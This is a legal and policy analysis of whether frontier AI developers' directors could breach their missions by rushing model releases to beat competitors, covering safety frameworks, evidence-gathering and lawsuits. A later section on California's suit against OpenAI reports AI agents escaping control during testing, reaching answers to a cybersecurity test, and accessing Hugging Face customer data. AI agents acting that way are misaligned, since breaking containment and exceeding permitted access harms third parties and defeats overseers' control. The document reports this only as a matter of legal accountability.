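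Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by racing itself. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. This is a serious problem for the defense, because the need to stay among the leaders does not give a company a reason to rush out any particular model.

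The best reply is that the leader meets each new danger first, so a careless leader could cause a catastrophe before anyone else's good example mattered. This matters less when the lead is small, because two companies a month apart will meet the same danger at nearly the same time whichever is first.

Every developer can also consider itself the careful one. If OpenAI releases a model early to stay ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic does the same to stay ahead of OpenAI, both take more risk for no gain. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that humanity's future depends on one company winning.

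#### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

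The statement directly attacks the idea that Anthropic is the careful developer. It would be weak evidence in court, even with the law professors Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor among its signatories, because it doesn't mention Anthropic's certificate or identify a release that should not have happened. The founder of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, both signed it, so the signatories plainly don't agree on what a careful company would do. The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is also overstated, since the company announced its biggest revision and publishes its old policies.

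Such a public challenge would help a plaintiff in one way, because Anthropic's directors could no longer simply assume that their company is more careful than its competitors. They should compare their safeguards before relying on any difference.

### Whether the lead depends on this release

A good test of this step came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He says no safety incident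 prompted it.

If Anthropic can delay six weeks for better security, its directors would struggle to argue that they couldn't delay a month for a test they had promised. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has just used up six weeks of its lead has less to spare, and nobody will know how much the delay hurt its competitive position until competitors release their next models. But the decision shows that Anthropic's leaders thought they could slow down alone without abandoning their strategy. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Each time it does so and remains a leader, it becomes harder to believe that any one release is essential.

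#### What the delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The estimate supports the claim that one company can't slow the whole field much by delaying a single training run. But it doesn't show that restraint by one company is pointless. It concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe Anthropic's next model will be by then, and safety was the main reason for the delay. It also doesn't measure how far Anthropic will fall behind. However, if six weeks make so little difference to when those capabilities arrive, it is hard to argue that the future of humanity depends on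 a few weeks in one model's schedule.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He later corrected the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

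These critics think Anthropic should slow down much more, so their view doesn't support a company's claim that it can't slow down at all. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be ruinous.

An involuntary delay supports the same conclusion. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the next quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI and others in those months, but he mostly blames the quality of its models. Because the government restricted both companies, this is weaker evidence of what happens to a developer that stops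 alone.

Even some people who want AI development to stop accept a narrow version of the competition argument. Lifland wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". On that view, competition justifies only the speed and risk needed to stay ahead. A board relying on this argument should therefore ask whether releasing to a few vetted customers, or releasing two weeks later, would serve that purpose just as well.

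### Whether the release still serves the mission

Even if the first three steps are true, the directors still have to compare the value of a better chance of leading with the danger of the release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful developer has a 40% chance of being in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and that an early release would raise this to 45%. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless developer leads and 5% if the careful one does.

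| Decision | Chance that the careful developer leads | Risk if it leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Release it and stay just as careful | 45% | 5% | 7.75% |
| Release it and become slightly less careful | 45% | 6% | 8.2% |

In the second row, the release lowers the overall risk by a quarter of a percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the released model adds less than about a 1 in 400 chance of catastrophe. The directors might be able to show that for a model that makes phishing emails easier to write, but probably not for one that helps novices make a pandemic virus.

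The third row is more worrying. The only reason to want this developer in the lead is that it is more careful than the others, and it has just broken its own safety rules to stay there. If employees learn that the developer sets its rules aside when a competitor schedules a launch, it may be less careful next time. In this example, the whole benefit disappears if the risk with this developer in the lead rises from 5% to about 5.6%.

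The directors can answer that one exception needn't ruin a company's habits, especially if they explain it and restore the rule afterwards. That is reasonable the first time. But the company will have competitors at the next release too, and the directors could use the same argument to justify another exception.

### What the developers' documents allow

#### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, which OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm". OpenAI must also say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, keep them stronger than the competitor's and share information to show this. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

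If OpenAI meets these conditions, it hasn't broken the framework and doesn't need the competition defense. If it doesn't, the clause makes the defense harder, because OpenAI had already decided when a competitor's behavior should count and its directors would be asking for a further exception. Fear that someone might release a dangerous model next month isn't enough. The clause also doesn't let OpenAI skip a test, because it covers only the level of safeguards.

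A less conspicuous provision lets competition affect ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' safeguards. This part of the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's weak safeguards affected the result. A plaintiff would want to know how much weight the group gave to those safeguards.

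#### Anthropic's conditions for a delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In February Anthropic had limited its promise to delay a highly capable model to cases where Anthropic has a clear lead, or where all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

OpenAI's framework sets a requirement and relaxes it when a competitor is careless. Anthropic's leaves the company free to proceed but commits it to delay when competition is weak or careful. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither of Anthropic's commitments applies, and its directors would be most tempted to take a risk. As a check, the February version requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from competitors.

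Anthropic's prospectus describes competition in more commercial terms. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but thought other measures to slow the frontier had to apply across the industry. It also told investors that its business would lose to competitors if it didn't succeed in using AI to improve AI. A court shouldn't read too much into this, because companies describe risks gloomily in a prospectus so that investors can't later complain they weren't warned. But a plaintiff could point out that the company was describing a danger to its business rather than to humanity.

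In February, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Five weeks after filing the prospectus, the company announced that it had unilaterally delayed its training run. The delay doesn't quite contradict the executive's statement, because a company can refuse to commit itself in advance and still decide to slow down later. But Anthropic's directors could no longer claim that slowing down alone was not an option.

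#### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter takes nearly the opposite approach to competition, promising that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and help it instead. Under the Charter, OpenAI can therefore use the competition argument against a careless competitor, but not against a careful one that is close to building AGI.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general relies on the Charter, so if the directors defended a risky release as necessary to beat Anthropic, he could ask why they weren't considering whether to assist Anthropic instead.

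OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't safety-conscious enough, perhaps quoting the Center for AI Safety. It could also say that nobody has met the Charter's typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That may soon change, since *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

### How a court would treat the defense

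Judges would usually let directors make this argument. It consists mostly of predictions about competitors and technology, which courts generally leave to boards. Anthropic's directors also have the safe harbor for balancing decisions. A court therefore wouldn't decide for itself whether humanity was better off with Anthropic ahead of its competitors.

The directors would still have to be informed, which here means knowing roughly what their competitors had, how those companies protected it and what would be lost by delaying. A board that assumed it was in a race without asking these questions would be much more open to challenge.

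#### Charities that said they couldn't survive

Charities with falling income have made a related argument. In 2006 the trustees of Randolph-Macon Woman's College in Virginia voted to admit men because they doubted it could compete for enough students as a women's college. Students and donors sued, but the Virginia Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2008, treating the college as a corporation rather than a trust.

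In 2015 the board of Sweet Briar, another women's college in Virginia, announced that the college would close because of "insurmountable" financial problems. The county attorney sued to stop the closure. This time the state's Supreme Court said that trust law could apply to a charitable corporation, and sent the case back to the trial judge. A settlement then brought in new leadership, alumnae raised millions of dollars, and the college stayed open.

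The first case helps directors who say that competition left them no choice, but Sweet Briar shows how wrong an honest board can be about that. The New York judge who refused to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings similarly warned that a board in financial difficulty might otherwise find it easier to sell up and choose a new mission than to preserve the old one.

All of these boards were worried about whether their institution could carry on. An AI developer that falls from first to second can still test its models, publish safety research and advise governments. The OpenAI Foundation has an even weaker claim to necessity, because its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. If OpenAI were close to collapse, its directors could compare themselves with the colleges' boards, but they would still have to explain why humanity needed OpenAI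 to continue.

#### Whether any fact could refute it

A company can use the competition argument to justify haste in almost any situation, because it can say it must protect its lead if it is ahead or catch up if it is behind. Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", but outsiders can't tell what evidence would convince the company of that.

The separate steps are easier to check:

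| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A competitor will soon release something just as dangerous | Competitors have paused, or their models are far behind |
| Humanity is safer with us in front | Competitors have equally good safeguards, or they copy our speed but not our precautions |
| We need this release to stay there | Earlier delays cost little, or a limited release would be enough |
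| The benefit outweighs the danger | Our own risk assessment reached the opposite conclusion |

A plaintiff wouldn't normally win just by proving one of these facts at trial, because directors are allowed to be wrong. The plaintiff would also have to show that the board knew the fact or deliberately avoided finding it out. It would help if boards wrote down beforehand what would persuade them to wait. A board that did so, and then waited when those conditions arose, would be much more believable the next time it said it couldn't wait.

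### Directors who own stock

If keeping the lead is good for humanity, it is usually good for the share price too. A director with a large stake might make the competition argument sincerely or to hide a financial motive, and the board's minutes would not show which.

Owning Anthropic stock doesn't by itself take a director outside the safe harbor, so a court would probably still defer to the founders. The trustees are better placed to judge whether competition justifies a risky release, because Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Their approval of a release on those grounds should persuade a judge more than the founders' would.

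OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the share price when they decide a safety issue. But the competition argument lets them reach the decision that stockholders would want while mentioning only the mission. A court could test their sincerity by looking at what they did when they were ahead. Somebody who wants to lead for the sake of safety should be willing to use some of that lead for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is decent evidence of such willingness, and so are OpenAI's pauses, though those came after accidents.

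If a court found that most of the directors who approved a release had a real conflict of interest and that no independent committee had reviewed it, the burden would probably shift to the directors to prove that the decision was fair. They would have to show that a competitor was about to overtake them and that a shorter delay or a smaller release wouldn't have been enough, which would be very hard after the events of 2026.

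## Evidence that would tie a release decision to a breach of mission

Most of the evidence about whether directors feared a competitor or wanted to close a sale is in the developer's own files. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that their version is more likely than not to be true. But proving that the company missed a test does not by itself prove that its directors breached the mission. The plaintiff must also prove each step in between, and each step requires different records.

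### What a plaintiff has to prove

| What to prove | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| What the framework required | The version in force that day, and internal guidance on how to apply it |
| What the company did | Test logs, drafts of the system card, incident reports |
| What the directors knew | Board papers, safety committee minutes, warnings from staff |
| Why they decided as they did | Messages about launch dates, sales forecasts, notes of the discussion |
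| How the decision bore on the mission | Risk assessments, written dissents, estimates of what a delay would cost |

The framework is the easiest evidence to get, since the developer publishes it, but its text may not settle what it required. Internal guidance can help. If the safety team wrote a month before launch that the framework called for a certain safeguard, the developer will struggle to argue afterwards that the wording was unclear.

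To find out what the developer did, a plaintiff would probably start with the system card, the safety report published with a model. The test logs are better evidence because they record when each test ran and on which version of the model. Developers often test an early version before they finish training the final one, so a system card can accurately describe a test that the developer never repeated on the model customers received.

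The directors' knowledge is usually harder to prove, because a court won't assume that directors know everything their engineers know. At OpenAI, attendance records could show whether Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was present when someone mentioned a missed test. He may sit in on OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

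Motive rarely appears in the minutes, which lawyers often help to write. Private messages and notes reveal more, as Greg Brockman's notes did in the Musk case. But a message urging staff to meet a launch date proves very little, because every product has one. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party for its GPT-4o model before safety testing had begun, and that the safety team felt pressured to finish in about a week. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but said it hadn't cut corners. A plaintiff would need more specific evidence than the party invitation, such as a message proposing to drop a test because it would delay the launch.

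The last item is how the decision affected the mission. A risk assessment from before the vote is much stronger evidence than one that an expert writes for trial. A staff member's written dissent is also useful if it was specific and reached the directors before they voted. It can help the directors too, because it shows that they heard the opposing view.

### How to get the records

#### Attorneys general

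California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purpose. He can demand documents and question people under oath before suing, and he doesn't have to decide first which law the charity may have broken.

Other states' attorneys general have also demanded records from OpenAI. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on behalf of 42 states in June 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led a letter from 16 states. According to Forkast, the letter demanded safety policies and testing procedures and warned OpenAI of sanctions if it failed to preserve documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with its own subpoena. These officials don't supervise OpenAI's charitable purpose,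 but their cases could produce records that California or Delaware could use.

The warning about preserving documents matters because chat messages are easy to delete. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats relevant to a lawsuit about its app store. He later told the jury it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

#### Stockholders

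Stockholders can demand to inspect a Delaware company's records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have a credible basis to suspect. One share is enough, so Anthropic stockholders who can't meet the $2 million threshold for a balancing suit can still look for evidence. Stockholders used section 220 before suing the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing, and Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages.

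In March 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records to a list of mostly formal documents. The list includes board and committee minutes, papers directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. It leaves out most emails and chat messages. To get anything else, a stockholder normally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential.

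The change makes it much harder to prove motive. It may also weaken oversight claims, because the list covers papers that directors received "in connection with" an action they took. If staff warned the directors about a missed test and the directors did nothing, the company could argue that the warning isn't on the list. The minutes might still record the warning, and if they contain no mention of safety, that is also useful evidence, as it was against Blue Bell.

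Stockholders in OpenAI Group can't use section 220 to demand the Safety and Security Committee's minutes, because the committee belongs to the Foundation and the minutes are the Foundation's records. They could probably get the unpublished contract that gives the committee its approval right, because section 220's list of records includes agreements of that kind between a company and its stockholders. Kolter and Paul Christiano have better access than any stockholder, since Delaware lets directors inspect their own corporation's records for purposes connected with their role.

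#### Employees, lawsuits and public reports

A subpoena is most useful when its drafter knows what to ask for, and employees can often tell them. SB 53 protects some employees who tell the state about dangers. Fortune reported that some former OpenAI employees have already written to regulators about the restructuring. Former employees can explain how the company normally ran its tests, but few will have seen the board's papers.

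Lawsuits over other matters can also help. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition cited the Musk trial when it asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), the coalition wanted him to obtain documents about conflicts of interest and find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

Developers must also publish some evidence, such as risk summaries under SB 53 and, in OpenAI's case, an annual report on its mission. These documents are unlikely to admit a breach, but a plaintiff can compare them with each other and with the internal records. A discrepancy may be enough to justify a section 220 demand.

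A company can normally keep its legal advice confidential, and a court can keep details of dangerous capabilities out of the public record. But directors who argue in their defense that they relied on legal advice usually have to disclose that advice.

### The September 2025 letter

Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware sent their letter about ChatGPT's safety on September 5, 2025, while still deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that they had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington earlier that week.

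The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, about young people who had died by suicide or committed murder after long conversations with chatbots, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*. They wrote that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work". The Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* adds that they called the deaths "unacceptable" and had asked about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance.

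The letter is the clearest official statement so far that unsafe deployment is a matter for charity law, because it said OpenAI's charitable mission *mandated* safe deployment. But it didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The version in force at the time set no threshold for how a chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager, so OpenAI could comply fully and still face a complaint about its mission.

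The letter also didn't claim that any director knew about the danger before the deaths. It would be more useful in a case about a later release, because it shows the chair had received a warning by a certain date. If a similar harm followed and the board's papers showed no discussion of the letter, a plaintiff would have good evidence that the directors ignored it.

In response, OpenAI agreed that teenagers and adults needed different standards of privacy and freedom, and said it was working on parental controls and software to predict users' ages, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Its directors could cite these steps as evidence that they took the warning seriously. Bonta noted that OpenAI had another incentive to make changes, since he and Jennings were reviewing the restructuring. That incentive weakened in October 2025,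 when they agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

### People v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had gained access to five customer datasets.

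The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The counts may differ partly because they use different definitions of an incident, which could be checked against the test logs.

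#### How close the complaint comes to a mission claim

The complaint has strong evidence of what OpenAI did, because the company admitted the losses of control. It is less specific about which rules OpenAI broke. "Internal policies" could include the Preparedness Framework, but also ordinary laboratory security rules. Breaking those rules could be just as dangerous, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken its published framework.

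The allegation about knowledge is ambiguous too. Bonta says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing those signs is crucial to an oversight claim against directors. Citing Reuters, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it. That suggests poor monitoring by the company but doesn't show whether its directors had received earlier warnings.

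Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he could prove that the directors made a safety decision with those priorities, he would be close to proving a breach of the mission-only rule. The rule covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", according to the memorandum from the California Attorney General's Office (2025), so it should apply to testing as well as releases. But evidence about a company's culture doesn't show why its directors made a particular decision, so he would need minutes or messages that do.

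He has had little success getting them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He can now ask the court to order OpenAI to produce more. Because he sued the Foundation as well as the company, he can also demand the safety committee's records directly from the charity.

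#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint's account of the subpoenas. No judge has yet ruled on which account is right.

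Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the testing nonprofit METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This shared weakness makes it harder to show that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies or misled people about them.

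OpenAI's later improvements don't help Bonta much, because California's evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence.

#### Why the complaint doesn't plead breach of charitable trust

The simplest explanation for Bonta's choice of unfair competition and public nuisance is that those claims fit the evidence he had. He sued only 47 days after serving his September subpoena. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its safety statements with what happened, without having to show that anyone relied on the statements or that the directors knew they were false. A nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. A claim for breach of charitable trust would probably depend on what the Foundation's directors knew and why they acted, which he says OpenAI won't tell him.

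The claims he chose also avoid some legal disputes. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI denied breaching a "purported charitable trust" and left open several other arguments, including how far his authority extends and whether California or Delaware law applies. Delaware law normally governs the duties of a Delaware corporation's directors, wherever they work. Which state's law applies is much less of a problem for claims under a California law against deceiving the public.

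Bonta may also have political reasons to avoid a charity claim. When he agreed not to oppose the restructuring, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Accusing the Foundation a year later of abandoning that purpose would invite questions about the deal. This is speculation, and the lack of internal records is enough to explain the choice.

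Other states have made similar choices. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT also includes claims of deceptive practices, public nuisance and negligence, among others, according to PPC Land (2026). Attorneys general are familiar with such claims, but a charity claim over a safety decision would be quite new. An April 2025 petition published by the San Francisco Foundation did ask Bonta to enforce OpenAI's charitable trust, but its first charge was that OpenAI had failed to protect charitable *assets*.

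The complaint is therefore not a decision that OpenAI kept to its mission. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he could try to add the claim after seeing the committee's minutes. If he gets the minutes and still doesn't add it, that will be better evidence that he thinks the claim is weak.

The choice affects what he can win. He wants orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement to every customer. A charity case would also let him ask the court to remove the Foundation's directors.

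### One release under five sets of facts

Suppose a company has OpenAI's structure, with a charity in control and a mission-only rule. Its framework requires it to test before any release whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The test takes ten days. The company releases the model on September 28 without running the test, and signs $400 million of contracts before the quarter ends on September 30. The cases in the table differ only in what people knew and why they went ahead.

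| What the records show | Claims that become plausible |
|---|---|
| The test failed to start, and nobody noticed until November | A penalty under SB 53, and a deception claim if the system card reported the test as done |
| An engineer told a senior executive before the launch, who left it out of the report to the board | The same claims with better evidence, and one against the executive for breach of duty |
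| The directors had read warnings about missed tests before two earlier releases and had done nothing | An oversight claim against the directors |
| The directors knew about the missed test, studied five related ones, recorded why those were enough and approved the release | A claim that the directors knowingly broke the law, but only a weak one about the mission |
| Staff told the directors that the danger might be serious; the chair answered that the contracts had to close by September 30, and the board approved the release | Breach of the mission, the mission-only rule and the duty to act in good faith |

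If the company missed a test its framework required and nobody noticed, it broke the framework by accident. A plaintiff then has almost no case against the directors, even if someone later misuses the model. If an executive hid the problem instead, that executive is in a worse position, because officers of a Delaware company owe it the same duties as directors. The directors would normally be protected if they had relied in good faith on the report they were given.

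The earlier warnings make the directors responsible for their own inaction. Two ignored warnings are far more persuasive evidence than one, because the directors could plausibly say they had overlooked a single warning in a long set of papers. The claim is still about their failure to monitor the company, and a plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that they were motivated by money.

The careful directors have a good answer to a claim that they breached the mission, because they looked at the danger and had reasons to think it was small. Skipping the test was still illegal under SB 53, though they could have avoided that violation by amending the framework first.

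The sales target is the first evidence that ties the release to a purpose other than the mission. Waiting would have delayed public use of the model by ten days and made the company miss its target for the quarter, and the chair mentioned only the target. The other directors could say that they had other reasons, or that the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would want some sign that they had considered these reasons before the vote. If the chair's message is the only explanation on record, the claim that the directors breached the mission is strong, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

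The same message would prove less at Anthropic, whose directors are supposed to consider stockholders' financial interests and are protected by the balancing safe harbor. A plaintiff there would do better to claim that the directors knowingly violated SB 53.

The records a plaintiff can get also affect what they can prove. Suppose the chair sent the message about the contracts privately, and the minutes record only that the board discussed five related tests and the threat from a competitor. A stockholder who used section 220 would probably get only the minutes and see a careful board worried about a race, while an attorney general who obtained the private messages would see that the board wanted to meet its financial targets.
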